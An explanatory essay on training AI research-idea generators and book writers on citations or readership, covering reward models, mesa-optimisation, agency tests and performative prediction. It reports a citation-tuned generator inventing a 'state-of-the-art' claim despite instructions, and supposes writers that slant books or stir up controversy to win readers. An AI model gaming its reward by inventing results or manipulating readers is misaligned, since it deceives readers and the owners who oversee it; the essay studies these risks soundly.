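A language model split each of about 100,000 papers into a research goal and a description of the idea, with instructions to leave out the results. Half of the papers were used to train a reward model that predicts the citation class from the goal and the idea. The other half were used to train the idea generator, a model with 8 billion weights. The generator first learned to imitate the published ideas. It then wrote four ideas for each goal, and reinforcement learning favoured those with a higher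 predicted citation class.

The reward model chose the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. It was within one class of the right answer 90.6% of the time, so it seldom rated a rarely cited paper as highly cited.

For each of 7,472 goals, Kale and colleagues then asked three OpenAI models whether each generated idea was impactful compared with the real paper's idea.

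| Language model judging the ideas | Untuned generator | After imitating published ideas | After citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

All three models ranked the citation-tuned generator first, which is evidence that the reward changed something they could detect, but their ratings of the ideas' quality differ widely. By majority vote, about half the ideas are as good as published work. GPT-5.1, the strictest, rejected four out of five, although the share it accepted had grown almost sixfold.

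These rates are safer to use than the citation-weighted score that Kale and colleagues also report. Their formula gives each idea accepted by the vote between 1 and 5 points, depending on the class of the real paper. With 3,860 accepted ideas, the average over all goals would be at least about 0.93, even if those ideas corresponded to the least-cited papers available. The reported average is 0.763, so either the calculation or the formula must be wrong.

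As with Scientific Thinker, nobody carried out the ideas, and only language models judged them. Their instructions listed criteria including novelty, clarity and feasibility, but not predicted citations. A higher rate therefore means that the ideas looked better to a language model, which is only indirect evidence that researchers would cite them.

### Surface cues

Kale and colleagues criticise the earlier system for learning from high-citation and low-citation abstracts that address different research goals. They argue that this makes the system sensitive to surface cues, such as the wording of a paper's results or the popularity of its topic.

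The topic-matched pairs answer part of this criticism, because Scientific Judge improved on those too, but none of the controls held the phrasing constant. The printed examples also show the judge relying on reputation. It correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would beat a paper on extracting information from text, and gave the report's "brand power" as one reason. In another case it chose a report on a language model over a paper with formally verified proofs, and Tong and colleagues praise it for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield".

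That is good forecasting, because the language-model report did get more citations. If it were used to reward a writer, it would favour popular subjects over careful work on obscure ones.

Kale and colleagues' method handles phrasing better, at least in principle, because they tried to remove results from the descriptions. But they extracted only one goal and one idea from each paper, so their reward model was never given a successful and an unsuccessful idea for the same goal either. They also report that a simple statistical model using only the words in the research goal predicts the citation class correctly 34.5% of the time. The topic alone therefore helps predict citations, and a reward model can score well partly by recognising popular problems.

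Scientific Judge and the reward model of Kale and colleagues also cannot check whether anything in the short descriptions they are given is true. In published papers, a claim in the abstract usually has an experiment behind it. A tuned generator can write the claim without the experiment, which would be the causal form of Goodhart's law.

### A record that nobody set

Kale and colleagues print five research goals with the ideas that each version of their generator produced. One goal is face anti-spoofing, or detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system. The citation-tuned generator produced a proposal for MAViT, a design that combines colour, infrared and depth images. The proposal includes a claim of "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" with far fewer labelled examples than older methods needed.

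Nobody had built MAViT or tested it on any dataset. Kale and colleagues had told every version of the generator to leave out expected results, and had explicitly banned the phrase "state-of-the-art". Their commentary on the sample praises its technical detail but doesn't mention the claim.

This could be specification gaming. Highly cited papers often report record results, so a generator might learn that announcing a record raises its predicted citation class. But only one of the five citation-tuned samples claims a record, which is too few to establish a trend, and Kale and colleagues do not propose this explanation. The version trained only to imitate published ideas also broke the rules, for example by promising "better performance", so the generator may have learned to make such claims from published papers.

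Tong and colleagues' examples raise the same doubt, because both their untuned and tuned models wrote abstracts that reported experiments nobody had run. The prompt made this likely by asking for an abstract "as if you were writing it for a typical academic paper". Counting such claims in the thousands of ideas from each version of a generator would show whether the citation reward made them more common.

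Invented results would be harder to justify from an AI writer whose only goal is accuracy, because results can be checked against its sources. If the writer's owner added a citation reward of this kind, the reward would not penalise invented results, so the accuracy check would have to catch them.

### Why aim at impact

Kale and colleagues make a serious case for using citations anyway. Most systems that propose ideas aim for novelty, clarity or feasibility, because a grader can assess these immediately. But an idea can sound original and be useless. A citation shows that later researchers at least found a reason to mention the work, and a citation count combines the decisions of many people over several years. Past citations are also harder to game because a model cannot flatter the people who made them.

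*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) provides some evidence for this. A language model proposed 200 research ideas, half after looking up papers published before June 2023 and half without looking anything up. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the next 30 months for close matches. Each idea received the score of its best match, based on that paper's citations and whether it appeared at a leading conference. Ideas with no match scored zero.

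The ideas based on earlier papers scored 0.297 on average, compared with 0.119 for the rest. Another language model had rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas based on earlier papers, those it rated as more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). This supports the complaint that novelty ratings are a poor guide to what researchers will take up.

The same results cast doubt on the evidence for the two citation-trained systems. The language model's ratings of expected impact also correlated negatively with the later scores, at −0.22. If language models are that bad at recognising impact, more favourable judgements from them are weak evidence that the ideas have improved. However, Jiang used only one model as a judge and asked it for ratings instead of a choice between two papers. The voters that Tong and colleagues selected did well at choosing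 between real papers.

Jiang's own measure has faults too. The model that proposed the ideas had training data up to December 2023, which may have included some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. The measure also penalises ideas that nobody else pursues, a fault Jiang calls conformity bias. A model tuned on this score would do best by proposing whatever many researchers were about to publish.

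For a publisher of science books, past citations could be a reasonable guide to which subjects researchers want surveyed, but they are a worse guide to how a book should describe its sources. Kale and colleagues' data would be particularly unsuitable for deciding how to describe sources, because the team removed about 32,000 review and survey papers, which are the most similar to what the accuracy-only writer produces.

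### Feeding back the system's own citations

Scientific Judge and the reward model of Kale and colleagues learned from a fixed citation record, which neither generator's output can change. With live feedback, the system's own texts would help create the data for its next update.

AI-generated papers can already earn such citations. *Project Rachel* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers created an AI academic identity called Rachel So, published more than ten AI-generated papers under that name between March and October 2025, and tracked how the academic world responded. Other work cited the papers, and Rachel So was invited to review a manuscript. To tune the writer on those citations, a developer would only need to add them to the reward.

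Live feedback could correct some mistakes that historical data cannot. If researchers tried MAViT and found that it didn't work, they might stop citing it, and the system would learn that announcing a record is not enough to earn citations. How reliably this happens depends on whether papers with correct results are cited more than papers with wrong ones, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The feedback would also be slow and scarce. Kale and colleagues left out papers published after 2024 because they had not had enough time to collect citations. A writer that publishes one book a month would have sixty books after five years. Comparing each book with every other gives 1,770 pairs, slightly too few for a useful reward model by Gao, Schulman and Hilton's results. Tong and colleagues had 720,341 pairs. After five years, the owner would probably also have replaced the model that wrote the early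 books.

An owner would therefore probably start with historical records and add live citations later. Even a small share of live citations would reward behaviour that a fixed record cannot, such as citing the system's own earlier books. The accuracy-only writer might also cite them, simply because they were among the sources it searched. Once citations count towards the reward, tuning would make self-citation more common unless the owner excluded it from the count. A system might also gain citations by changing what its field works on, but this would take much longer.

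### When machines do the citing

Excluding self-citations would not remove citations from other AI writers. Some of these, like SurveyWeave, choose sources partly by citation count. If many AI writers do this, a paper can gain citations because it already has them.

Suppose two equally good papers happen to have six and three citations. AI writers then add 90 more, each time choosing one of the two papers with probability proportional to its current count. On average, the papers end up with 66 and 33 citations. Although these totals look like the judgements of 99 readers, all their information about quality comes from the first nine citations, because the AI writers chose by citation count alone.

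That accident would end up in the training data. Tong and colleagues' rules would reject the original pair, because a lead of three citations is too small to mean much. The pair with 66 and 33 citations would pass and would even meet the stricter requirements for their main test. Training on such pairs would teach a reward model to look for a difference in quality where there was none.

People also follow citation counts, so AI writers would be strengthening an old tendency. Their similarity to each other may be new, though. Researchers have different habits and dislikes, whereas many AI writers could be running on the same few language models and search tools. If those tools favour a certain kind of abstract, a writer tuned on live citations could learn to produce it. For example, PaperQA2 ranks passages by similarity, which would favour those that repeat the wording of common questions.

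That doesn't necessarily make the texts less accurate. A passage that answers a question directly is also useful to people, and a program can check every claim against its source before citing it, which few human readers have time to do. Its citations would then be a better guide to accuracy than human citations are, but a program that read only the abstract would cite the MAViT claim as readily as a real result.

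## The difference between an optimised text and an optimising writer

A writer tuned on citations or sales will usually produce text that earns more of them, but that alone doesn't make the writer an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) explains why with the example of a bottle cap. The cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. The optimiser was the person who designed the cap, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold the water in.

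Tuning is a search too, since the algorithm repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction raises the score. An owner who tunes a writer on readership is therefore already using at least one optimiser, the tuning procedure. Hubinger and colleagues ask when the resulting model will be a second one, which they call a mesa-optimiser. They compare the search to evolution, which produced both plants and people. Plants mostly follow fixed rules that helped their ancestors survive, whereas people can invent something entirely new, such as a computer.

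A popular book could come from an optimising writer or from one that isn't optimising. Researchers have proposed several tests for telling the two apart, which sometimes give conflicting results.

### Four writers and a change of taste

Imagine four versions of the AI system that writes books about battery research:

- The **untuned writer** is the accuracy-only writer, which nobody has ever tuned on readership.
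- The **once-tuned writer** went through tuning on readership last year. Its owner then froze the weights.
- The **monthly writer** gets new weights every month, tuned on the latest readership figures.
- The **planning writer** has frozen weights, but it reads the sales figures for its own books and plans the next one to sell well.

The first three see only the papers and a fixed set of instructions when they write. For years, readers have preferred bold prose. Then several famous battery claims collapse, and readers suddenly prefer cautious prose with plenty of caveats.

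The untuned writer carries on, because its books are as cautious as the papers. The once-tuned writer keeps writing bold books and loses readers. The monthly writer stays bold until the next retuning and then becomes more cautious. The planning writer changes with its next book, as soon as it sees the new taste in the sales figures.

Suppose caution is scored from 0 to 10, and the level readers prefer jumps from 3 to 8. The untuned writer stays at 6, the level the papers justify. The monthly writer starts at 3 and closes half the gap with each retuning, moving to 5.5, 6.75 and then about 7.4. After the first retuning, it is still further from readers' preference than the untuned writer, which doesn't respond to readers at all. Closeness to readers' preference is therefore poor evidence that a writer is adjusting towards it.

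### Does it return to the target?

One test is Alex Flint's 2020 definition of an optimising system as a part of the world that reliably ends up in one of a few target states. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) quote this definition in *Discovering Agents* and compare it with their own.

To apply it, someone has to name a target and a wider range of starting points. The system passes if it moves to the target from anywhere in that range, and still reaches it after a disturbance that leaves the system within the range. A ball in a valley passes because it rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a bottle cap fails because it doesn't put spilled water back in the bottle.

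In the thought experiment, the target is a book within half a point of readers' favourite level of caution, and the disturbance is the change of taste. Let *c* be the caution of the monthly writer's current books, *r* the level readers want and *k* the share of the gap that each retuning closes. Then

*c*(next month) = *c* + *k*(*r* − *c*)

Each monthly retuning multiplies the gap by 1 − *k*. With *k* at one half, the books reach the target after four retunings. But if the owner overreacts so much that *k* is above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the previous error, and the books swing between timid and reckless without settling.

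The whole loop of writer, books, readers, figures and retuning passes the test. The model alone fails it, because it would stay bold for ever. Kenton and colleagues point out that Flint's definition doesn't settle which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. This is a drawback when trying to work out whether the model has a goal, but an advantage when predicting what the books will be like next year.

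The result also depends on the target. If someone deletes a citation from the untuned writer's draft, the writer's accuracy checks may well restore it. The writer could therefore pass when the target is "text that matches the papers" but fail when it is "text that readers want".

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and ends up on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability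 is 0.30.

If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has been able to learn this will go left instead, so it passes the test. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it won't adapt if the pipe gets wider.

The full procedure includes two further checks, each of which cuts a link between cause and effect. One tests whether the system adapts because of the effects of its actions. Suppose battery papers and readers become more cautious in the same year. The untuned writer would follow the papers but seem to be following the readers. It would become just as cautious if the owner locked every book in a vault, so it can't be adapting in order to affect readers.

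The other check distinguishes the system's goals from its means. The planning writer might adapt to readers only because sales bring in money. If it stopped adapting when sales no longer brought in money, readers were only a means, but if it kept adapting, they were the goal.

Frozen systems usually fail the main test. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, they say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the finished model generally is not. By this reasoning, the once-tuned writer is not an agent, but the tuning that produced it was part of one, because the tuning would have produced a cautious writer if readers had preferred caution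 last year.

Tuning on predicted readership instead of real readership doesn't change this conclusion. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposal to reward a recommendation system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. If that model learned from records of past users, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the records, then the predictions, and then what the system recommends. A reward model trained on book sales would pass changes in readers' reactions on to the writer in the same way.

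Language models complicate the matter because their behaviour can change while their weights stay frozen. The planning writer, for example, adapts to new figures that arrive in its context. The once-tuned writer may have failed only because nobody told it about the change. A fair test would have to tell it about the change without telling it to write differently, since obeying an instruction such as "be more cautious" would show only that it follows instructions.

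Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict also depends on which variables the investigator includes. An investigator who included exciting titles but left out sales could mistake the titles for the planning writer's aim, when they were only a way to sell books.

### Does it search over options by their results?

The first two tests concern behaviour, but Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by what happens inside it. It must search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. For a writer that optimises for readers, this would mean choosing

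*a*\* = the option *a* with the highest *M̂*(*a*)

where *M̂*(*a*) is the writer's own prediction of how many readers option *a* would attract. The planning writer passes if it sketches five outlines, estimates the sales of each and develops the one with the highest estimate.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser is broader than this, because the objective doesn't have to concern the world outside the text. SurveyWeave compares several outlines before it writes a survey, so it searches, but it judges the outlines by features such as coverage. Whether a search is aimed at readers depends on what the system predicts about each option.

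We can't tell from sales figures what goes on inside a model. Hubinger and colleagues note that it is hard to check whether a given model is an optimiser, because researchers have a limited ability to interpret neural networks and no precise general definition of an optimiser. They add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the kind of coherent goal that worries them.

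A writer could pass both behavioural tests without searching. Suppose the planning writer only follows the rule "if the last book sold badly, add caveats". It would adapt correctly when readers came to prefer cautious prose. If readers later wanted shorter books, it would keep adding caveats and make its books longer.

Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, makes a similar point with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One finds the best move by searching possible moves and replies, and the other looks up each position in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, but the second now loses to almost anyone. Shah argues that saying a system has a goal means predicting what it will do in new circumstances.

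Shah warns that people may also talk about goals because they don't know how something works, as they once used gods to explain rain. "The writer wants readers" might only stand in for a mechanism that nobody has found yet. The phrase is useful if it predicts, better than a list of the writer's habits would, how the writer will react when readers' tastes change.

| Writer | After readers turn to cautious prose | Returns to readers' taste? | Would act differently if its books affected readers differently? | Searches by predicted readership? |
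|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | Stays as cautious as the papers | No | No | No |
| Once-tuned | Stays bold | No | The frozen model wouldn't; the tuning process would have | Unknown, but it has no current figures to search with |
| Monthly | Changes after retuning | The loop does; the model alone doesn't | The loop would; the model between retunings wouldn't | Not necessarily |
| Planning | Changes with its next book | Yes | Yes, once it learns of the difference | Yes, if it compares plans by expected sales |

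### From selection to goals

The planning writer's owner gave it sales figures and told it to use them, so it is no surprise that it aims at readers. It is much less obvious whether tuning alone could turn the once-tuned or monthly writer into something similar. The argument that it could goes like this:

1. The owner keeps or reinforces whatever brings in more readers.
2. The surviving writer is therefore good at attracting readers.
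3. A writer that is good at attracting readers probably aims to attract them.
4. It will therefore go on pursuing readers when conditions change.

The owner's selection may be weak, because sales depend partly on luck and one book a month gives few results to learn from. Even if the selection is strong, the surviving writer is good at attracting the readers it was tuned on, and it can quickly lose that ability, as the once-tuned writer did.

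The step from attracting readers to aiming to attract them is the most disputed. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the inference that selecting for something produces a system that optimises for it. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, yet people don't generally try to maximise copies of their genes, and many use contraception. This counterexample shows that the inference isn't valid by itself, although a particular AI system might still optimise for what it was selected for.

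Turner's positive account starts from what a reward does during training. In the simplest of the methods he discusses, the algorithm updates the weights *θ* after each text by

*θ* ← *θ* + *η*(*R* − *b*) ∇ log *π*(text | papers)

Here *R* is the text's score, *b* is a typical score and *η* sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that text more likely. The update makes a text more likely if it scores above *b* and less likely if it scores below. The score only scales the change to the weights, and the model never receives it as input.

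If the high-scoring books opened with bold claims, the update strengthens whatever produced those claims. This could be a thought about readers or just as well a habit of starting with the largest number in the paper. Turner asks why a system rewarded in a blue room would come to care about the reward any more than about the blue walls. If readers, high scores and bold prose always occur together during tuning, selecting for one selects equally for the others. Hubinger and colleagues describe a program rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors, it might head for the doors or for some other red object.

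Turner's conclusion is narrower than his title may suggest. His argument makes it doubtful that an AI writer would care about its score, but leaves open whether it would care about an audience. By a "reward optimiser" he means a system that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. A writer that wanted real readers, even if they never showed up in its score, would not be one. Turner expects trained systems to end up pursuing something that accompanied reward in the past, which for an AI writer could be bold prose or readers.

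A change in readers' taste would help to show whether a writer that was tuned once wants readers, wants a high score or has a fixed habit. Suppose the writer learns that readers now prefer cautious prose, but that an old reward model, which favours bold prose, will still score its books. It will become cautious if it wants readers, and stay bold if it wants a high score or has a fixed habit.

### Replies to Turner

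One objection to Turner's argument is that he generalised from too few training methods. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as the update above. Other systems plan explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the best Go and chess programs, which developers have built to search through possible moves. A publisher could likewise attach a readership predictor to an AI writer and have it search for the plan with the highest predicted readership. That writer would aim at predicted readership by design, regardless of what tuning alone would have produced.

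Another reply is that a language model may already have the idea of pleasing readers before anyone tunes it, because its training data includes a great deal of publishing advice. Turner thinks reward mostly strengthens thoughts the system was already having, and a robot that picks up litter begins with thoughts about litter. A language model may write in its plan that readers love a surprising first line, and if plans like this precede high scores, tuning makes them more common. Turner says in the essay that he had not yet analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would change his argument, which leaves a gap in the case against goals.

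Hubinger and colleagues also offer a reason why tuning might favour a model that does its own searching. Suppose the writer faces *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a different approach. Training can supply *P* bits of optimisation in total, where one bit is enough to halve the set of options. The model can learn to do *x* bits of searching for itself in each situation, and teaching it to do so uses up *f*(*x*) of the training. Each situation then gets

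(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits altogether. Say that *P* is 1,000 and each bit of searching costs 50 bits of training to teach. With 10 situations, spending everything on fixed habits gives each situation 100 bits, while spending everything on search gives only 20. With 200 situations, habits give 5 bits each and search still gives 20. A writer with one steady audience of battery engineers could therefore do well on habits, whereas one that serves 200 audiences with different tastes would gain more from working out what each of them wants.

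Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It shows only which solution would score better, and training may never find that solution. Still, they suggest that tasks involving people may make learned optimisers more likely, because people often pursue goals and predicting them requires some ability to reason about optimisation.

In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the competing views into a common framework. In this framework, training favours any motivation that leads to behaviour that gets the motivation selected. Such a motivation could be a desire for reward, a collection of habits or even an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that motivations that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results later. It also concedes that the framework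 leaves out how an AI system might change its motivations by reflecting on them.

The monthly writer is an awkward case for this framework because it never finishes training. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asks what happens to the selection model in general if AI systems keep learning after deployment. If readers' taste changes often, a habit that did well in March may do badly in June. Repeated retuning would then favour a writer that can infer current taste from its context, provided the context contains evidence of it. The monthly writer has only papers to read, so it can't do this, and it adapts only when its owner retunes it.

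Selecting for readership can therefore produce a writer that tries to attract readers, but high readership doesn't show that a writer is trying to. The case for thinking so is weakest if the writer sees only papers and serves one stable audience, and much stronger if it sees readership figures and serves many changing audiences.

### Planning a chapter and planning an effect on readers

A long book needs planning even if nobody cares how it sells. The writer must introduce terms before using them, avoid reporting the same result twice and leave room for a comparison in chapter nine. Some AI safety researchers think that a system that can handle such long tasks will, almost by definition, behave as if it wants things. It has to notice setbacks and find its way back to its target, which is much of what people mean by wanting.

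Others reply that an AI system could write a novel full of foreshadowing without pursuing any goal beyond the novel. They also expect much of the apparent drive to come from the software around the model, which repeatedly prompts it to plan, criticise and revise. The dispute is hard to settle because the two sides don't agree on how to measure whether a system is merely a tool.

For the accuracy-only writer, both sides can be partly right. It repairs a broken outline and searches again when it finds too few papers, so by Flint's test it is an optimising system whose target is a finished, faithful book. But it can finish that book without considering who will buy it. A writer can plan where to put a caveat because the source includes one, or because it expects the caveat to win over sceptical buyers.

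To distinguish a writer that plans only the text from one that plans for sales, we can tell it that its book will be locked in a vault and never read. The first still has reason to put the chapters in order, but the second has no reason to polish the title. The test isn't perfect, because a language model may disbelieve the story or write a good title out of habit.

Clarity is a harder case because it involves predicting a reader's mind. A writer may define "anode" early because it predicts that a newcomer would otherwise get lost. But it can consider whether a newcomer who read the page would understand it without trying to bring any newcomer to the page. The same distinction applied to Drexler's adviser, which was scored on how things would go if the client followed its plan. The distinction blurs once the writer uses its picture of the reader to decide what the reader should believe about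 the book, such as that it is too important to put down.

### Who is responsible for the loop

If the monthly writer's model has no aim concerning readers, it makes no sense to blame the model when the books become misleading. The owner chose readership as the score, kept retuning the model to raise it, and could have stopped. The owner therefore bears the main responsibility, even without wanting anything false in the books, because someone who keeps rewarding whatever attracts readers and never checks whether it is true can foresee that some of it will be false.

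The owner still has this responsibility when the retuning is automated. They may make no decision in a given month, but they decided to start the process and leave it running.

People in such a loop could still blame one another. A commenter on Shah's essay worries that when AI systems don't pursue strong goals of their own, people can plausibly blame humans for bad outcomes, which makes it easier for the systems' creators to deny that they must help solve the problem. A developer could say that it only supplied a model, and the publisher that it only gave readers what they wanted. Readers have the best excuse, since someone who buys a book about batteries seldom knows that the purchase will help train the AI that writes the next one. The developer's share of the blame depends on what it knew, and would be large if it sold a service for tuning writers on sales and had seen accuracy fall in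 its own tests.

Kenton and colleagues describe a technical version of the same evasion. In a common reinforcement learning design, a component called the critic predicts the reward for each action, and another called the actor uses those predictions to choose what to do. An analyst who treats the critic as the only agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world, because the critic's only objective is accurate prediction. Kenton and colleagues call this incorrect, since the two components together steer the world towards reward. Likewise, a publisher who connects a reward model that only predicts sales to a writer that only produces what the model scores highly has built a system that pursues sales.

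The planning writer makes choices of its own, such as leaving out a discouraging result, and these may surprise its owner. But the owner supplied the sales figures, asked for a book that would sell and published it without reading it. The risk of such a surprise was a reason to check the book first, so being surprised is a poor excuse for having published it.

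## When a writer gains by changing its readers

In the story of the four writers, readers turned to cautious prose because of a run of failed battery claims, which none of the writers caused. But books also change their readers. If the same people buy the next book, a writer can gain readers by changing what people want, as well as by giving them what they already want.

Suppose a publisher plans two books on why batteries wear out. If the first book is honest, it and its sequel each attract 100 readers. The first book could instead present a small disagreement between two laboratories as a battle for the future of the field. Some people find that tiresome, so only 80 read it. But many of those 80 take sides and talk about it, and 150 people buy the sequel to find out who won.

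| First book | Its own readers | The sequel's readers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Stirs up a needless controversy | 80 | 150 | 230 |

If the owner credits the first book only with its own readers, honesty wins by 100 to 80. If the owner also credits it with the sequel's readers, at a weight of *w* each, the controversy wins when

80 + 150*w* > 100 + 100*w*

which holds for any *w* above 0.4. The metric is readership in both cases. Only the horizon differs, meaning how far into the future the outcomes credited to one text extend, and it determines which book the owner's tuning will favour. In a longer series, a lower weight is enough. If the controversy lifts every later book from 100 readers to 150, and each book counts γ times as much as the one before, the controversy wins once γ exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.

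A long horizon can also protect honesty. If readers realise that the quarrel was trivial and only 110 people buy the sequel, *w* would have to exceed 2 for dishonesty to score higher, which is more than any sensible weight. This is the hope behind tuning on renewals, and behind OpenAI's plan after the GPT-4o episode to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But it works only if readers discover that they were misled, which is harder with a slanted book than with a false one.

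An owner can lengthen the horizon by accident. Suppose two versions of the writer have each written two books, and the owner keeps the version whose second book sold better. Although the owner compares the sales of only one book from each, the controversial version wins by 150 to 100 because its first book created demand for its second.

A writer can change its sources as well as its readers. Researchers who read the first book might begin their own papers with its simplified account of why batteries fail, and the sequel could then repeat that account and agree perfectly with the new papers. Publishing a book doesn't affect the accuracy score *A*(*t*, *s*) as long as the papers *s* are fixed. Once *s* depends on the writer's earlier books, a training scheme that credits the first book with the sequel's accuracy would reward the writer for influencing the literature, even if the owner never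 looks at sales. One publisher's books would probably have little effect on the literature, but the effect could be much larger in a field where most researchers read machine-written surveys instead of the papers.

### Fitting readers and moving them

A prediction can alter the thing it predicts. If a bank expects a customer to default and charges more interest as a result, the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their framework, a model with weights θ gives rise to its own distribution of data, *D*(θ), because people react to what it predicts. They define its performative risk as

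PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

where ℓ is the model's error on a single case *Z*. The weights appear twice, since they determine both the predictions and the people the model has to predict.

A model can therefore be good in two senses. It is stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from its use, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower error after people had reacted to that other model.

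Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, similarly, that a bookshop displays a forecast of the share of readers who will like a bold book. With a neutral forecast of 50%, 60% of readers would like it, and each 10 points added to the forecast raises that share by 3 points. A forecaster who ignores this effect displays 60%, and 63% of readers like the book. After retraining on that result, the forecaster displays 63%, and 63.9% like it. The figures settle at the stable solution of 64.3%, where forecast and outcome agree.

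A forecaster judged only on squared error does best by forecasting 75%, even though only 67.5% of readers then like the book. The forecast is 7.5 points too high, but its average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable forecast, because the exaggeration has made readers more alike and therefore easier to predict.

The monthly writer works like the forecaster who keeps retraining. Each update fits it to its current readers without comparing them with the readers a different book would have produced, and reaching the optimal solution requires that comparison. Retraining still moved the forecaster's readers from 63% to 64.3%, so a loop can change its audience even if no part of it searches for that change.

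Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped roughly like a bowl with a single lowest point) and people don't react too sharply to small changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. A publisher generally can't rely on this guarantee for a neural network, because neural networks generally don't satisfy the convexity condition. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

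*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can be far from optimal, and develops algorithms that minimise the performative risk directly. "Optimal" here means best for whoever deploys the model. Optimising in this way would be welcome in a collision warning system, since drivers ought to react to its warnings. For a publisher, it would mean looking for the books that produce the most profitable readers.

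### Tracing the incentive

An owner can use a method from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) to check in advance whether a scoring rule gives the writer a reason to change readers' minds. The method uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and marks which variable the system chooses and which one it is supposed to maximise. The paper's example is a system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, because posts change opinions and opinions affect later clicks.

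They suppose the system could choose its effect on opinions separately from all its other effects. If the expected number of clicks would then differ from what the best strategy already gets, the system has an "instrumental control incentive", meaning that influencing opinions is useful for getting clicks. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the system's choice, through opinions, to the score. The opinions people held beforehand can't be the target of such an incentive, however useful controlling them would be, because no arrow leads from the posts to them.

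In the example of the two books, the first book affects readers' opinions, which affect the sequel's readership and therefore the score. If the first book's score includes only its own readers, the sequel's readership can't affect it. An owner could also score each text on a prediction of how the original readers would respond, the proposal Kenton and colleagues later examined. Everitt and colleagues stress that the predictor must not learn the effects of earlier posts, and they suggest training it on posts offered one at a time.

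Their method has limits, which they acknowledge. The diagram doesn't distinguish a strong incentive from a negligible one. The analyst has to know the causal relationships already, and the diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. The theorem is also about the best possible strategy, which a trained model may never find.

### Would training find it?

abramdemski's *Partial Agency* (2019), a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, includes a short story about this problem, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. The employees of a company argue over what its all-purpose prediction machine will learn to do. An intern observes that several different predictions might each come true if the machine announced them, so the machine must somehow choose among them. A widely read battery book could be in that position. If it announces that the industry will switch to sodium, investors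 may make it so, and the same might be true if it announced a switch to solid-state cells.

The story's mathematician replies that the machine doesn't choose in this way. Its learning rule only nudges each output towards what would have matched past events, so its predictions may keep cycling without settling on a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, which pays traders for improving on the current forecast. Traders can also profit by causing an event that nobody else expected. No character has the whole answer, and none of their arguments is an established result. But the mathematician and the economist describe different training procedures, which researchers can compare.

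Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied hidden incentives in deliberately simple programs in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score, and hidden if training wouldn't lead the learner to that behaviour, even with unlimited capacity and practice. They worried that changing the training procedure could reveal a hidden incentive, even if the score stayed the same.

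In one test, a program repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers wanted a program that considers only the current round, so cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here. Like the controversial first book, it gives up some reward now to improve conditions later.

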